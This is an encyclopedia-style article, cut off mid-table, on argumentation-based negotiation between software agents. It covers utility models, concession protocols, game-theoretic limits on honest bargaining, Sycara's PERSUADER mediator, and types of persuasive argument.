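# Argumentation-based negotiation between software agents

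## What software agents negotiate about and how

Argumentation-based negotiation (ABN) is a way for computer programs to bargain by exchanging reasons as well as offers. A program that wants a service from another program can propose a price. Under ABN it can also explain why it cannot pay more, dispute something the other program believes, or promise a favour in return. The approach grew out of research in the 1980s and 1990s on multi-agent systems, the branch of computer science that studies how independent programs interact.

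*Automated Negotiation* (Jennings, Faratin and colleagues, 2001) defines an agent as a self-contained computer system that sits in some environment and acts there flexibly and autonomously to meet its design objectives, often on behalf of a person or a firm. Negotiation is necessary because each agent controls its own behaviour. Other agents cannot order it to do something, so they have to convince it. Older agents follow beliefs, goals and plans that programmers wrote out explicitly. Newer ones, described in *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025), draw their behaviour from a large language model, a network trained on vast amounts of text, and can talk to one another in ordinary language.

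In negotiation, a group of agents tries to reach an agreement that all of them can accept. Jennings and colleagues apply the term to both cooperative and self-interested agents. Rahwan, Ramchurn and colleagues (2004), in *Argumentation-based negotiation*, use a narrower definition, in which agents with conflicting interests and a desire to cooperate divide scarce resources. These resources can be goods, money, time, services or anything else an agent needs. Conflicting interests give an agent a motive to distort what it tells the other side.

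*Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, by Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, describes an early design for British Telecom in which agents prepare a quotation for a customer who wants a new network. One agent acts for the customer service division, others for the design, legal, surveying and sales departments, and several more for outside firms that check whether a customer is creditworthy. To choose among those firms, the customer service agent negotiates with their agents over four issues: the price of the check, its quality, the completion time and the penalty for breaking the contract. It negotiates more cooperatively with the design department, which belongs to the same company, and only over time and quality.

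### A contract over price and delivery date

In a simplified version of the credit check, with invented figures, a buyer's agent and a seller's agent have two issues to settle, a price between £100 and £200 and a delivery date between day 1 and day 11. An offer, or proposal, is a possible deal that one agent puts to the other, such as £150 on day 8. An offer may also be partial, leaving an issue open. The set of all possible deals is the agreement space, which has one dimension for each issue. Here it has two, with price along one axis and delivery date along the other.

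Each agent needs some way to compare deals. The usual device is utility, a number stating how much the agent values a deal. Faratin and colleagues build on a scheme from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, in which an agent scores each issue between 0 and 1, multiplies each score by a weight for the importance of that issue, and adds up the results:

u(x) = w₁V₁(x₁) + w₂V₂(x₂) + … + wₙVₙ(xₙ)

Here xⱼ is the value that the deal gives to issue j, Vⱼ is the agent's score for that value, and the weights wⱼ add up to 1. Suppose the buyer weights price at 0.4 and date at 0.6, and its scores fall evenly from 1 at the lowest price and earliest day to 0 at the highest price and latest day. The seller's scores rise evenly from 0 to 1 over the same ranges, and it weights price at 0.7 and date at 0.3. A deal at £150 on day 8 is then worth 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.38 to the buyer and 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3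 × 0.7 = 0.56 to the seller.

Suppose that walking away is worth 0.5 to each of them. The buyer will turn this deal down and the seller would take it. All the deals that an agent would accept make up its region of acceptability. Its reservation price is the worst price at which it would still make the deal, and with more than one issue that price depends on the rest of the contract:

| Delivery | Lowest price the seller accepts | Highest price the buyer accepts |
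|---|---|---|
| Day 3 | £163 | £195 |
| Day 6 | £150 | £150 |
| Day 8 | £142 | £120 |

On day 3, any price in a range more than £30 wide suits both agents. On day 6 exactly one price does, and on day 8 none does. Each agent knows at most its own column of this table. Faratin and colleagues point out that, at the outset, the agents may not know whether a deal is possible.

### Negotiation as a joint search

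Jennings and colleagues describe negotiation as a joint search of the agreement space. Each agent starts with its own region of acceptability and some way of rating the points inside it. The agents take turns suggesting points, or whole regions, that might be acceptable. The search ends when they find a point that lies in every agent's region, or when the rules require them to stop.

A negotiation protocol specifies which agent may send which message at each stage. At a minimum, it must allow agents to make offers and respond to them. In a Dutch auction, where the auctioneer calls out falling prices until somebody accepts one, even silence counts as a response. A proposal-only protocol permits only offers, acceptances, rejections and withdrawals. Vente, Kimmig and colleagues (2020) report in *The current state of automated negotiation theory* that research on automated negotiation focuses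 mostly on protocols of this kind.

The space of possible agreements can change during a negotiation. A car salesman who offers a year's free insurance adds an issue, which gives the space a new dimension. The regions that agents find acceptable can also grow, shrink or shift, because circumstances change or because one agent persuades another to see the matter differently. Argumentation-based negotiation (ABN) focuses on changes brought about by persuasion.

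Critiques are a small step beyond bare offers, but they already help agents search for a deal. A critique is a reply that picks out the unacceptable part of an offer. If the seller opens with £150 on day 8 and the buyer can only refuse, the seller learns neither the reason nor which way to move. It may cut its price as far as £142 and still fail to get a deal. From a critique, it would learn that the price is fine but the date is too late. It could then try £170 on day 3, which is worth 0.60 to the buyer and 0.55 to the seller. A counter-offer would also give the seller information, since it names a specific deal the buyer would take, but the seller would have to work out what was wrong with its first offer.

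### Three families of method

Researchers have designed negotiating agents in three main ways. In the game-theoretic approach, they model a negotiation as a game between self-interested players and look for protocols and strategies with provable properties, for instance that neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. The proofs usually assume that the agents know every possible outcome and have unlimited computing power.

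Heuristic methods assume bounded rationality, meaning that agents make decisions with limited time, information and computing power. The agents follow rules of thumb, such as conceding faster as a deadline approaches or imitating the other side's concessions, and settle for good deals rather than the best ones. Designers can seldom predict how such agents will interact, so they have to test them in simulation.

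Argumentation-based methods let agents send further information with their offers or between them. Most models in the other two families assume that each agent starts with complete preferences and keeps them throughout, and the extra information is useful when that assumption fails. Rahwan and colleagues list ways this can happen. An agent may lack the facts or the time it needs to compare two deals, or it may have no settled view about a product it hasn't encountered before. Its preferences may also rest on a mistake. For example, a buyer that prefers one make of car because it wrongly believes that make is safer than the others will bargain hard for something that does it no good.

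### What an argument is for

In ABN, an argument is information that an agent sends either to justify its own position or to change the other agent's. The credit check can show both uses. Suppose the seller's staff are busy with other work until day 8, so no earlier date is possible. From day 8 onwards, no price suits both agents, so the negotiation is likely to fail.

If the seller explains about its staff, it justifies its position. The buyer's preferences don't change, but it now knows that pressing for an earlier date is pointless, and it can turn to other issues or another supplier. To reach a deal, the seller has to change what the buyer wants. Suppose the buyer cares about speed because it believes its own customer is waiting for the result, and the seller points out that the customer's office is closed until day 9. If the buyer accepts this, an early date loses most of its value.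 Suppose its weight on the date drops from 0.6 to 0.2, and its weight on price rises to 0.8. On day 8 the buyer will now pay up to £145 and the seller will still take £142, so a deal that was impossible before is now possible within that narrow range.

If the office really is closed, the argument has corrected a mistake and both sides gain, but if the seller made it up, the buyer has signed a contract it should have refused. An agent therefore has to judge an argument on its merits and then allow for the sender's credibility. In the model that Kraus, Sycara and Evenchik (1998) set out in *Reaching agreements through argumentation*, a message can change the receiving agent's beliefs only through that agent's own evaluation of it.

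Protocols for ABN differ in the messages they allow. These are the common additions to plain offers and replies, with examples from the credit check:

| Message | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Critique | The unacceptable part of an offer, and possibly why | "The price is fine, but day 8 is too late." |
| Justification | A reason for the sender's own position | "I cannot deliver sooner, because my staff have other work until day 8." |
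| Assertion | A claim about the world | "Your customer's office is closed until day 9." |
| Challenge | A demand for the grounds of a claim | "How do you know that it is closed?" |
| Threat | Harm that the sender will do if the other refuses | "If you refuse, I will take no more orders from you." |
| Promise | A benefit that the sender will provide if the other accepts | "If you accept, your next check is half price." |
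| Appeal | A reason to accept that requires no action by the sender | "You took a later date last month and lost nothing by it." |

Justifications and assertions work by explaining, while threats, promises and appeals work by pressure or attraction. Morveli-Espinoza, Nieves and Tacla (2020), in *Measuring the strength of threats, rewards, and appeals in persuasive negotiation dialogues*, class these last three as rhetorical arguments. Rahwan and colleagues observe that the request "if you do this, I will do that" is a promise when the other agent wants "that" to happen and a threat when it does not. Some designers avoid this ambiguity by giving threats and promises separate locutions, which are message types defined by the protocol. Some protocols also keep a commitment store, a public record of what each agent has asserted or promised.

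Jennings, Parsons and colleagues (1998), in *On Argumentation-Based Negotiation*, warn that constant threats may benefit an agent in the short run but still be a poor strategy if it must deal with the same partners again.

Arguments can make agreement more likely, by persuading an agent to accept deals it would have rejected, and faster, by settling an issue so that agents no longer have to bargain over it. But agents must also construct arguments and evaluate the ones they receive, and in *Automated Negotiation*, Jennings and colleagues called these overheads considerable. They expected agents that can argue to remain a small but important class of automated negotiators.

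### Where the idea came from

Much of the early work took its examples from business and from disputes between people. Katia Sycara used labour negotiations as a test case in the mid-1980s. *A framework for argumentation-based negotiation* (Sierra, Jennings and colleagues, 1997) drew on business process management, and its agents back their proposals with arguments that can change the recipient's mental state. Kraus and colleagues borrowed their types of argument from studies of human negotiation for three practical reasons: what persuades people might also work between programs, agents may one day have to bargain with people, and designers can more easily follow a dialogue that resembles a human one.

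Philosophers supplied a vocabulary for the dialogues themselves. In 1995 Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe distinguished six types by the situation in which a conversation starts and the goal it serves. Walton and Macagno (2007), in *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity*, set them out as follows:

| Type of dialogue | Starting situation | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Conflicting points of view | Resolve the conflict by verbal means |
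| Negotiation | Conflicting interests and a need to cooperate | Make a deal |
| Inquiry | General ignorance | Increase knowledge and agreement |
| Deliberation | A need for action | Reach a decision |
| Information-seeking | One party's ignorance | Pass on knowledge |
| Eristic (quarrelling) | Conflict and antagonism | Reach a provisional accommodation |

In this scheme, negotiation and persuasion are different activities. A commitment in a persuasion dialogue is a claim the speaker stands behind as true, whereas a commitment in a negotiation is a concession of goods or services, made in the hope of getting a comparable one back. Real conversations move between types of dialogue, and Walton and Macagno consider such a shift legitimate when the second dialogue helps the first. In one of their examples, a builder proposes house foundations two feet deep and the owner wants five. The builder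 points out that he gave way over the steel girders in the roof and says it is now the owner's turn. A sensible owner rejects that trade and asks what the government's standards require, how deep the neighbouring foundations go and how great the earthquake risk is. The two stop bargaining to find out, and resume once they know.

ABN lets a program carry out this kind of shift. Jennings and colleagues describe sending an argument as a step out of the negotiation protocol and into a separate protocol for arguing, which has its own rules. When the argument is over, the agents return to the offers where they left them. In 2001, Jennings and colleagues had no firm rule for when an agent should start arguing. They wrote that it makes sense only when arguing will help the negotiation, but they had not turned that into a criterion a program could apply.

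## Bargaining with offers alone: the concession protocol and its limits

How much agents gain by arguing depends on how well they can do without it. The standard test case is the monotonic concession protocol, in which two agents start with demands that favor themselves and then make concessions step by step. Gilad Zlotkin and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced it to computer science in 1989 and developed it in their 1994 book *Rules of Encounter*. Agents using the protocol usually follow a strategy that the economist Frederik Zeuthen published in 1930.

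Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1989), in *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains*, imagined two postmen who meet at the post office, each with a set of letters to deliver. They may exchange letters before setting out, so that one can take everything for a distant street and save the other the walk. The utility of a deal to a postman is the distance it saves him compared with delivering his own letters alone. If they fail to agree, each delivers his original letters, so neither can lose by negotiating.

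### The rules and the strategy

Endriss (2006), in *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*, gives the rules for two agents in a general form:

1. In each round, both agents propose a deal at the same moment.
2. If one agent's proposal gives the other at least as much utility as the other's own proposal does, they have an agreement. If both proposals pass this test, a coin toss decides between them.
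3. Otherwise, each agent either repeats its proposal in the next round or concedes, which means proposing a deal that the other agent likes better than the last one.
4. If neither concedes, the negotiation ends in the conflict deal, the outcome without an agreement. It is worth 0 to both.

The protocol is called monotonic because an agent can't take back a concession. The number of possible deals is finite, so the agents can't concede forever and every negotiation ends. But the rules don't determine who should concede, or by how much. An agent that concedes too readily gets a poor deal, but it risks getting no deal if it never concedes.

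Under Zeuthen's strategy, the agent with more to lose from a breakdown gives way. Each agent's willingness to risk conflict is

risk = (utility of own offer − utility of the other's offer) / utility of own offer

An agent's risk value is what it would lose by accepting the other's offer, divided by what it would lose if the negotiation failed. The agent with the lower risk value concedes, and if the values are equal, both do. An agent that concedes gives up just enough to make the other's value lower than its own, so that the other has to concede next.

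In a hypothetical case, agents A and B both want the ten free hours on a shared computer for their owners' jobs. They divide the time in whole hours, and each hour is worth one unit of utility to the agent that gets it. A first demands 8 hours, which leaves B with 2. B demands 7, which leaves A with 3. If A accepted B's offer, it would lose 5 of the 8 hours it demanded, so its risk value is 5/8, or 0.625. If B accepted A's offer, it would lose 5 of its 7, so its risk value is 5/7, or 0.714. A has the lower value, so it concedes. Demanding 7 would only make the values equal, at 0.571, so A drops to 6.

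| Round | A demands | B demands | A's risk | B's risk | Who concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 5/8 = 0.625 | 5/7 = 0.714 | A |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 3/6 = 0.500 | 3/7 = 0.429 | B |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 1/6 = 0.167 | 1/5 = 0.200 | A |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | Agreement |

Strictly, the strategy requires each agent to open with its own best deal, but the example uses openings of 8 and 7 to show unequal risks. Zlotkin and Rosenschein also treat a concession as sufficient if it makes the risks equal. Under that rule, the demands would run 7 and 7, 6 and 6, then 5 and 5, and the agents would reach the same agreement.

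The risk value is also a break-even probability. Suppose A thinks that B will refuse to concede with probability p. If A insists on 8 hours, it can expect 8 × (1 − p), and if it accepts B's offer, it gets 3 for certain. The two are equal when p is 0.625, so A can tolerate up to a 62.5 per cent chance that B will refuse. B can tolerate up to a 71.4 per cent chance that A will refuse, which puts B in the stronger position. In 1956 the economist John Harsanyi derived the strategy from assumptions of this kind, which Endriss (2006) sets out in the lecture slides *Bilateral Negotiation*. The assumptions are that both agents follow the same rule and maximise expected utility, that each correctly estimates how likely the other is to refuse, and that an agent never becomes less likely to refuse when it has more to lose by giving in.

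### What holds and what fails

Harsanyi proved that two agents using the Zeuthen strategy end up with the deal that has the highest product of utilities. The proof takes a few lines. Write x for A's offer and y for B's. A concedes when

(u_A(x) − u_A(y)) / u_A(x) ≤ (u_B(y) − u_B(x)) / u_B(y)

Multiplying out and cancelling the common term leaves

u_A(x) × u_B(x) ≤ u_A(y) × u_B(y)

So the agent whose offer has the lower product always moves. In the example, A's opening offer has a product of 8 × 2 = 16 and B's has 7 × 3 = 21. A's move to 6 raises its product to 24, and B answers with an offer whose product is 25, the highest possible for any division of ten hours. The agreement is therefore Pareto optimal, meaning that no other deal would make one agent better off without making the other worse off, since such a deal would have a higher product.

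The strategy has a weakness in the last round. Suppose the computer has only nine free hours, and each agent has come down to demanding 5 and offering 4. The risks are equal, so both should concede. If they do, each offers the other 5 hours, and a coin toss decides who gets them, for an average of 4.5 each. But if A knows that B will concede, A does better to refuse and take 5 hours for certain. B can reason the same way, and if both refuse to concede, both get nothing. The Zeuthen strategy is therefore not in equilibrium, since an agent can gain by departing from it while the other follows it. This problem doesn't arise with ten hours, because the agents can split the time evenly.

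Even a flaw of half an hour matters to people who design agents. *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) describes representatives of rival companies meeting to agree on how their machines will negotiate. If a strategy is in equilibrium, a company can reveal that its agent uses it and no competitor can exploit that knowledge. If it isn't, the companies have a reason to build agents that use a different strategy.

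Zlotkin and Rosenschein fix this by having the agents choose at random in the last round. With nine hours, each should concede with probability 8/9 and stand firm with probability 1/9. Neither can then gain by choosing differently, but in an average of one negotiation in 81, both stand firm and lose the deal, which lowers each agent's average from 4.5 hours to 4.44. For the postmen, they also found a solution that avoids this loss, which is to let the agents propose lotteries as well as fixed divisions. They proved that the Zeuthen strategy is then in equilibrium. In the computer case, an agent could propose four hours each and a coin toss for the ninth.

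Calculation is a harder problem. Two agents can divide ten identical hours in only eleven ways, but two postmen can divide n letters in 2ⁿ ways, which is about a million for 20 letters and a billion for 30. For each division, the agent must also find the shortest round trip. Jennings and colleagues note that the strategy needs an exponential number of utility calculations in every round.

A simpler protocol works better. Each agent names one deal, and the deal with the higher product of utilities wins, with a coin toss to settle ties. An agent's best strategy is to name its favourite among the deals with the highest product. Endriss points out that this strategy is both stable and efficient, a combination the Zeuthen strategy can't guarantee. When the agents have complete knowledge, rounds of concession serve little purpose, because either agent could work out the outcome before making its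 first offer. Exchanging messages becomes useful once the agents have something to learn from each other.

### Conceding by the clock

Heuristic agents manage without most of that knowledge. In the model that Faratin and colleagues published in 1998, an agent can make its offers depend on how much time is left. A buyer that bargains over a price calculates its offer in round t as

price(t) = p_min + α(t) × (p_max − p_min)

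α(t) = k + (1 − k) × (t/T)^(1/β)

Here p_min is the lowest price the buyer would propose, p_max is its reservation price and T is its deadline. The constant k sets the opening offer, and β sets the shape of the concessions. A seller uses 1 − α(t) in place of α(t), so that its price falls from the top of its range. With k at 0, a deadline of ten rounds and a range from £100 to £150, the buyer's offers look like this:

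| Round | β = 0.2 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £100 | £105 | £132 |
| 5 | £102 | £125 | £144 |
| 9 | £130 | £145 | £149 |
| 10 | £150 | £150 | £150 |

An agent with a β below 1 hardly moves until the deadline is close. Negotiation researchers call this tactic Boulware, after a General Electric executive known for making one offer and sticking to it. If β is above 1, the agent is a conceder and moves quickly towards its limit. Other tactics respond to dwindling resources or to the other side's behaviour, and an agent can combine several by giving each a weight.

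The buyer can do all this without knowing the seller's utility function or searching through every possible deal, but it loses the guarantees. Suppose the seller would go as low as £140 but gives up after round 5. A buyer with β at 0.2 is still offering £102 at that point, so the negotiation fails, although any price from £140 to £150 would have suited both. A buyer that conceded sooner would have made the deal, but it would also overpay a patient seller. No setting is best against every opponent. Designers rely mainly on simulation, though *A Service-Oriented Negotiation Model between Autonomous Agents*, by Sierra, Faratin and Jennings, gives initial proofs about when such negotiations converge.

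When a deal covers several issues, an agent can also make its offer more attractive without lowering its own utility. Jennings and colleagues describe a trade-off mechanism that picks a deal close to the other side's last offer from among those equally good for the sender. In the credit check, the buyer is indifferent between paying £150 for delivery on day 6 and £195 for delivery on day 3. The seller's utility is 0.50 for the first and about 0.73 for the second. If the seller has been asking for high prices, the buyer can switch to £195 on day 3 at no loss. Agents that only trade offers can therefore find some joint gains, which weakens any claim that they need arguments to do so.

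### What the ten-hour example takes for granted

A could calculate B's risk value only because the example gave it B's utilities. A also needs those utilities to know whether its own offer counts as a concession, although Endriss notes that an agent can tell whether the other side has conceded from its own utility alone. Suppose B would get four hours on another machine if the talks failed. Only the hours B gets beyond those four now count as a gain, and the deal with the highest product of gains is 3 hours for A and 7 for B. A can't work this out unless it knows about the other machine. If B only pretends to have that machine and A believes it, B gets two extra hours.

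Zlotkin and Rosenschein considered having the postmen announce their letters before they bargain, and found that whether a postman gains by lying depends on which deals the protocol allows. In one of their cases, each postman would have to walk 8 units to deliver his own letters. If both are honest, they toss a coin for who delivers everything, and each saves 4 units on average. If one hides a letter for a nearby address, the other has to deliver all the declared letters, and the liar walks only 2 units to deliver the hidden one, saving 6. But if the postmen can propose lotteries with any odds, the same lie lowers the liar's expected saving to 3.75.

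The example also assumes that both agents can put a number on every deal. Rahwan and colleagues list six reasons why an agent may be unable to compare two deals, and any of them could affect A:

| What goes wrong | In the ten-hour case |
|---|---|
| It lacks relevant information | A does not know how long its owner's job will run. |
| It lacks the resources to get the information | A trial run would settle the matter, but A has no budget for one. |
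| It has the information but no time to process it | Thousands of old log files would give an estimate, but A must reply within a minute. |
| Its beliefs are inconsistent or uncertain | One log shows that the job takes four hours and another that it takes eight. |
| Its preferences are unformed | The job is of a new kind, and nobody has decided what the result is worth. |
| Its preferences are incoherent | A ranks evening hours above night hours, night above morning, and morning above evening. |

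In the first four rows, A may be able to find a correct figure with more facts or more time. When preferences are unformed, there is no figure yet, and when they are circular, no utility function can represent them. Jennings and colleagues stress that people find it extremely hard to state consistent preferences over outcomes, which matters when an agent bargains for a person. Zlotkin and Rosenschein were more optimistic in 1996, because a program can have consistent preferences and an explicit measure of utility even if people do not. Both points can be true, since a program may consistently pursue utilities that don't match what its owner wants.

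An agent's preferences can be complete and still rest on a mistake, like those of the car buyer with the false belief about safety. Suppose A believes that the job takes eight hours, when a software update has cut it to four. B may know about the update, but a proposal-only protocol gives B no way to mention it, so A's ranking of the deals stays the same however many offers they exchange.

When the hours are identical, it hardly matters that a rejection gives no reason, since B can only want more of them. But if B's job can run only in the daytime, it matters which hours B gets, and ten distinct hours can be divided in 1,024 ways. When B turns down an offer of the last four, A can't tell whether B wants more hours or different ones. B's own offers give some clues. *An empirical study of interest-based negotiation* (Pasquier, Hollands and colleagues, 2010) reviews a design by Zeng and Sycara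 whose agent revises its estimate of the opponent's reservation price after each offer, but that agent bargains over price alone. With many issues, the lack of reasons can make the search for an agreement very long, though it rarely makes agreement impossible.

The agents also can't discuss anything except the ten hours. B may have spare storage that A badly needs, and might gladly trade some for a sixth hour, but the protocol requires a set of possible deals fixed in advance, and storage isn't in it. Faratin's group did build agents that can add or remove issues during a negotiation. But Jennings and colleagues argue that an agent will generally have no basis for valuing an unfamiliar element in an offer unless the sender can argue for its worth. Pasquier and colleagues later tried to fill this gap by adding talk about goals to a concession protocol, and simulated the results.

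Finally, the example leaves out the time and computing power that calculation takes. An agent with bounded rationality has limited amounts of both, and its circumstances may change while it calculates. Jennings and colleagues compare the problem to chess, where a best strategy exists but would take too much computation to find, so knowing that it exists doesn't help anyone play well. They add that a theory of perfectly rational agents is little help in designing a real one, because all rational agents are equally good under such a theory.

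### Game theory's reply

Game theorists have answered several of these complaints, some before computer scientists raised them. The clearest case is private information. In the late 1960s Harsanyi showed how to analyse games in which players do not know each other's utilities. Each player has a type, such as "has another machine" or "has no other machine", and everyone knows how likely each type is. A player chooses the strategy that does best on average and revises its probabilities as it watches the others act. Offers therefore carry information. If B would hold out longer with another machine than without one, each round in which B holds out raises the probability that B has one.

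Pasquier and colleagues object that this replaces one unrealistic assumption with another. The agents may not know each other's types, but they are assumed to start from the same probabilities, and in practice people disagree about those too. The objection is fair for agents from different firms that have never met, but weaker in a large market with good records, where agents can estimate the probabilities from past deals.

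Mechanism design, the branch of game theory that deals with choosing rules, offers a way to handle lies. According to its central result, the revelation principle, any outcome that a set of rules produces when every agent plays its best strategy can also be produced by simpler rules. Under these simpler rules, each agent reports its private information once and has no reason to lie. Zlotkin and Rosenschein applied this approach to agents that share tasks. They proved in 1996 that agents can't gain by lying if they bargain over the probability that each one does all the work, and if the tasks are concave. Concavity means that adding a set of tasks never creates more extra work when an agent already has more to do. Database queries have this property, but the postmen's letters don't.

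The revelation principle poses a problem for advocates of ABN. A long exchange of claims and challenges is also a mechanism, or set of rules, so in theory a single round of honest reports could replace it. Pasquier and colleagues reply that reporting everything can take a great deal of effort, and that negotiators have good reason to keep their reservation prices private. The argument about effort is stronger, because a well-designed mechanism can make honesty safe, at least if the agents trust whoever runs it.

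Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite considered bargaining between a seller with one item and a single possible buyer. Each knows its own valuation of the item but only the probabilities of the other's, the two valuations are independent, and it is uncertain whether a trade would be worthwhile. They proved in 1983 that no procedure can ensure a trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does while also giving both a reason to be honest, leaving neither worse off on average for taking part, and running without outside money.

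Suppose an item is worth £40 to the seller and £60 to the buyer. The rules could charge the buyer the seller's stated value and pay the seller the buyer's, so that neither could improve its own price by lying. But the buyer would then pay £40 and the seller would receive £60, so somebody else would have to supply the missing £20. Without a subsidy, some worthwhile trades must fail. If both valuations are equally likely to fall anywhere between £0 and £100, the best possible procedure produces a trade only when the buyer's valuation is at least £25 higher than the seller's. It captures about 84 per cent of the possible gains, but the trade in this example fails because the gap is only £20.

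The theorem applies to every exchange of unverifiable messages, with or without arguments. Self-interested agents that argue still have a motive to overstate their costs, and the theory of cheap talk examines what they can communicate despite it. Arguments can get around the theorem only by changing the conditions it assumes. For example, a seller that can prove its costs with an invoice no longer has private information about them. The theorem also doesn't cover agents built to be honest with each other. Otherwise, ABN and proposal-only protocols are both limited by each agent's ignorance of the other side's utilities.

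The complaint about fixed preferences is ambiguous, because "preferences" can mean preferences over outcomes or preferences over offers. Suppose A's job earns 10 if it finishes tonight, 6 if it finishes tomorrow and nothing if it doesn't finish. A can have five hours tonight or eight hours tomorrow. It knows that eight hours are enough and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that five are. Tonight's hours are then worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 on average and tomorrow's are worth 6, so A prefers tomorrow. When B tells it about the software update, A raises its estimate to 90 per cent. Tonight's hours are now worth 9 on average, so A prefers tonight.

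A's ranking of the deals has reversed only because a belief has changed. Its underlying utilities are still 10, 6 and 0. Game theory can handle this, since players often revise their beliefs. Rahwan and colleagues take much the same view, writing that a rational agent would modify its preferences only on receiving new information. A's underlying preferences would change if, say, its owner decided that finishing tonight no longer mattered. Standard game theory takes such preferences as given.

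Game theory can therefore handle what ABN calls a change of preferences, but not within a proposal-only protocol. To model B's remark about the update, a game theorist has to add a stage at which B can make it, and the agents are then exchanging more than offers. The model must also include the update as a possibility from the start, because an agent that has never considered it has no probability to revise. The same applies to the spare storage if it never occurred to A that it might be on offer.

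The reply also doesn't remove the burden of computing and communicating, and private information makes it worse. To apply the revelation principle in full, an agent would have to report its utility for every deal. That can mean 1,024 numbers for ten distinct hours and more than a billion for thirty. But if five of the ten hours fall at night, when B's job can't run, B can say so. If A believes it, A can take the night hours and the two need only divide the other five, which leaves 32 possible divisions.

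## Threats, promises and appeals: from a wage dispute to a formal model

Companies and unions can also spend a long time searching for a deal because one side hasn't said what it wants. In an example from Rahwan and colleagues, a company offers its workers' union a modified pension plan. The union turns it down because it wants shorter working hours, but it doesn't say so, and the company wastes its effort drawing up a different pension plan.

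The search can go badly, as an invented example shows. Suppose the union gives hours a weight of 0.5, wages 0.3 and pensions 0.2, and scores the offer at 0.1 for hours, 0.6 for wages and 0.5 for pensions. The offer's total value is then 0.33, but the union needs at least 0.5 to sign. Even a perfect pension plan would raise the total only to 0.43, so the company can't reach an agreement by improving pensions alone. If it instead cuts hours enough to raise the hours score to 0.5, the total rises to 0.53 and the union signs.

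A critique is enough here because the company can shorten the hours. If it had nothing more to give, a deal would depend on changing how the union judged the existing offer. Katia Sycara's program PERSUADER, which she developed between about 1985 and 1990, was an early attempt to automate this kind of persuasion.

### A mediator with a memory

PERSUADER mediated hypothetical disputes between a company and a union. A mediator usually arrives when the two sides have settled most secondary issues and are stuck on the last important ones. According to *Problem Restructuring in Negotiation*, the program negotiated separately with each party to guide both towards a compromise.

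To find a starting settlement, the program searched its memory for similar disputes. For a textile company in a recession, it might adapt a contract that another textile company had signed in hard times. If one side rejected the result, the program could either improve the compromise or generate arguments to change that side's view of it (Sycara 1990, *Dispute Mediation*). To improve the compromise, it worked out why the proposal had failed, looked up earlier failures of the same kind and reused their repairs. It also calculated utilities to check that the new compromise was better than the rejected one.

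To generate arguments, the program stored each party's goals as a tree, with broad goals at the top and the means of reaching them below. In a simplified tree, a company wants profit, which it can raise by selling more or by cutting costs, and it can cut costs by paying lower wages, employing fewer people or running the plant more efficiently. Suppose the union rejects a wage offer as too low. The program finds wages in the company's tree, moves up to costs, and searches for other ways the company could bring costs back down, such as employing fewer people. If the union's tree includes protecting jobs, the program generates the argument that a higher wage will lead to layoffs.

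An argument could change either the weight of an issue in the utility calculation or a contract's score on that issue. Suppose a company weights wages at 0.5, pensions at 0.2 and seniority rules at 0.3. (Seniority rules favour long-serving workers when a company promotes people or lays them off.) The proposed contract scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, for a weighted total of 0.45, and the company needs 0.5.

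| What the argument changes | New figures | Value of the same contract |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 0.45 |
| The importance of seniority | Its weight falls to 0.1 and that of wages rises to 0.7 | 0.55 |
| The expected effect of seniority rules | Their score rises from 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.54 |

One of the program's plans for this issue, meant for a company called Yellow-Jackets, used the argument that granting seniority would make the plant more efficient. The plan gave the argument a strength of 0.7 and listed its aim as changing the weight of the issue. Jennings and colleagues give an everyday equivalent, a car salesman who convinces a buyer that security matters more than mileage.

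*Persuasive Argumentation in Negotiation* (Sycara, 1990) treats this kind of persuasion as central to negotiation. The program could argue that a settlement would further a party's goals or that refusing it would endanger them. Arguments about danger sound like threats, but a mediator cannot lay anybody off. It predicts what the other side will do, and a party that believes the prediction learns something about the consequences of refusing. When the parties argue for themselves, the speaker can choose whether to bring those consequences about.

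### What the agents believe and want

Kraus and colleagues, including Sycara, dropped the mediator and tried to build agents that could argue in any domain. They took several types of argument from PERSUADER, along with the idea of ranking arguments by strength. They described an agent's state of mind in terms of four attitudes so that they could specify exactly what an argument changes.

Beliefs concern the world and the minds of other agents, and they may be wrong. Desires are the states of affairs an agent would like, each with a number for its importance. They may conflict, as when a union wants both higher wages and full employment but can't have both. Goals are a consistent set of desires that the agent has chosen to pursue. Intentions include all the goals and the steps that lead to them, and they must be consistent too. An agent may also intend something that serves none of its goals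 directly, because another agent has threatened it or promised it a reward.

An agent may intend to do something it cannot do alone. In one example, robots collect minerals on Mars, each for itself. A robot with skilled fingers may intend to dig in a dimly lit area but need another robot's camera to find its way. It therefore has to persuade the other robot to form an intention to help. Because an agent's intentions must be consistent, the other robot can take on the new task only by dropping any intentions that conflict with it, so the argument must give it a reason to do so.

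Kraus and colleagues also chose a logic in which an agent may believe one thing, and believe that it implies another, without drawing the conclusion. An argument can therefore persuade the agent by pointing out that conclusion, even if it contains no new facts. This would be impossible in the stronger logics used in many formal models of belief, where an agent automatically believes every consequence of what it believes.

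### Six replies to a refusal

An agent in this model begins with a plain request. If the other agent refuses, it has up to six types of argument to choose from, each with conditions that it checks against its own beliefs. The implemented agent tries them in this order, starting with the mildest:

| Argument | What the sender must believe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to prevailing practice | A third agent with the same goal did the same thing without harming that goal | A baseball player fears for his marks, and his teacher says that last year's star was an A student. |
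| Counterexample, or appeal to precedent | The other agent has itself done something open to the same objection | A robot refuses to survey hot ground, although it recently withstood greater heat. |
| Appeal to a past promise | The other agent once offered this action in return for a favour | Parents remind a child who promised to clean the house. |
| Appeal to self-interest | The action serves a desire of the other agent, which has not noticed this | An employee tells her company that it will need a Japanese speaker, so it should pay for her lessons. |
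| Promise of a reward | The sender can provide something that the other agent values more than what it would give up | The robot with skilled fingers offers to sort the other robot's samples. |
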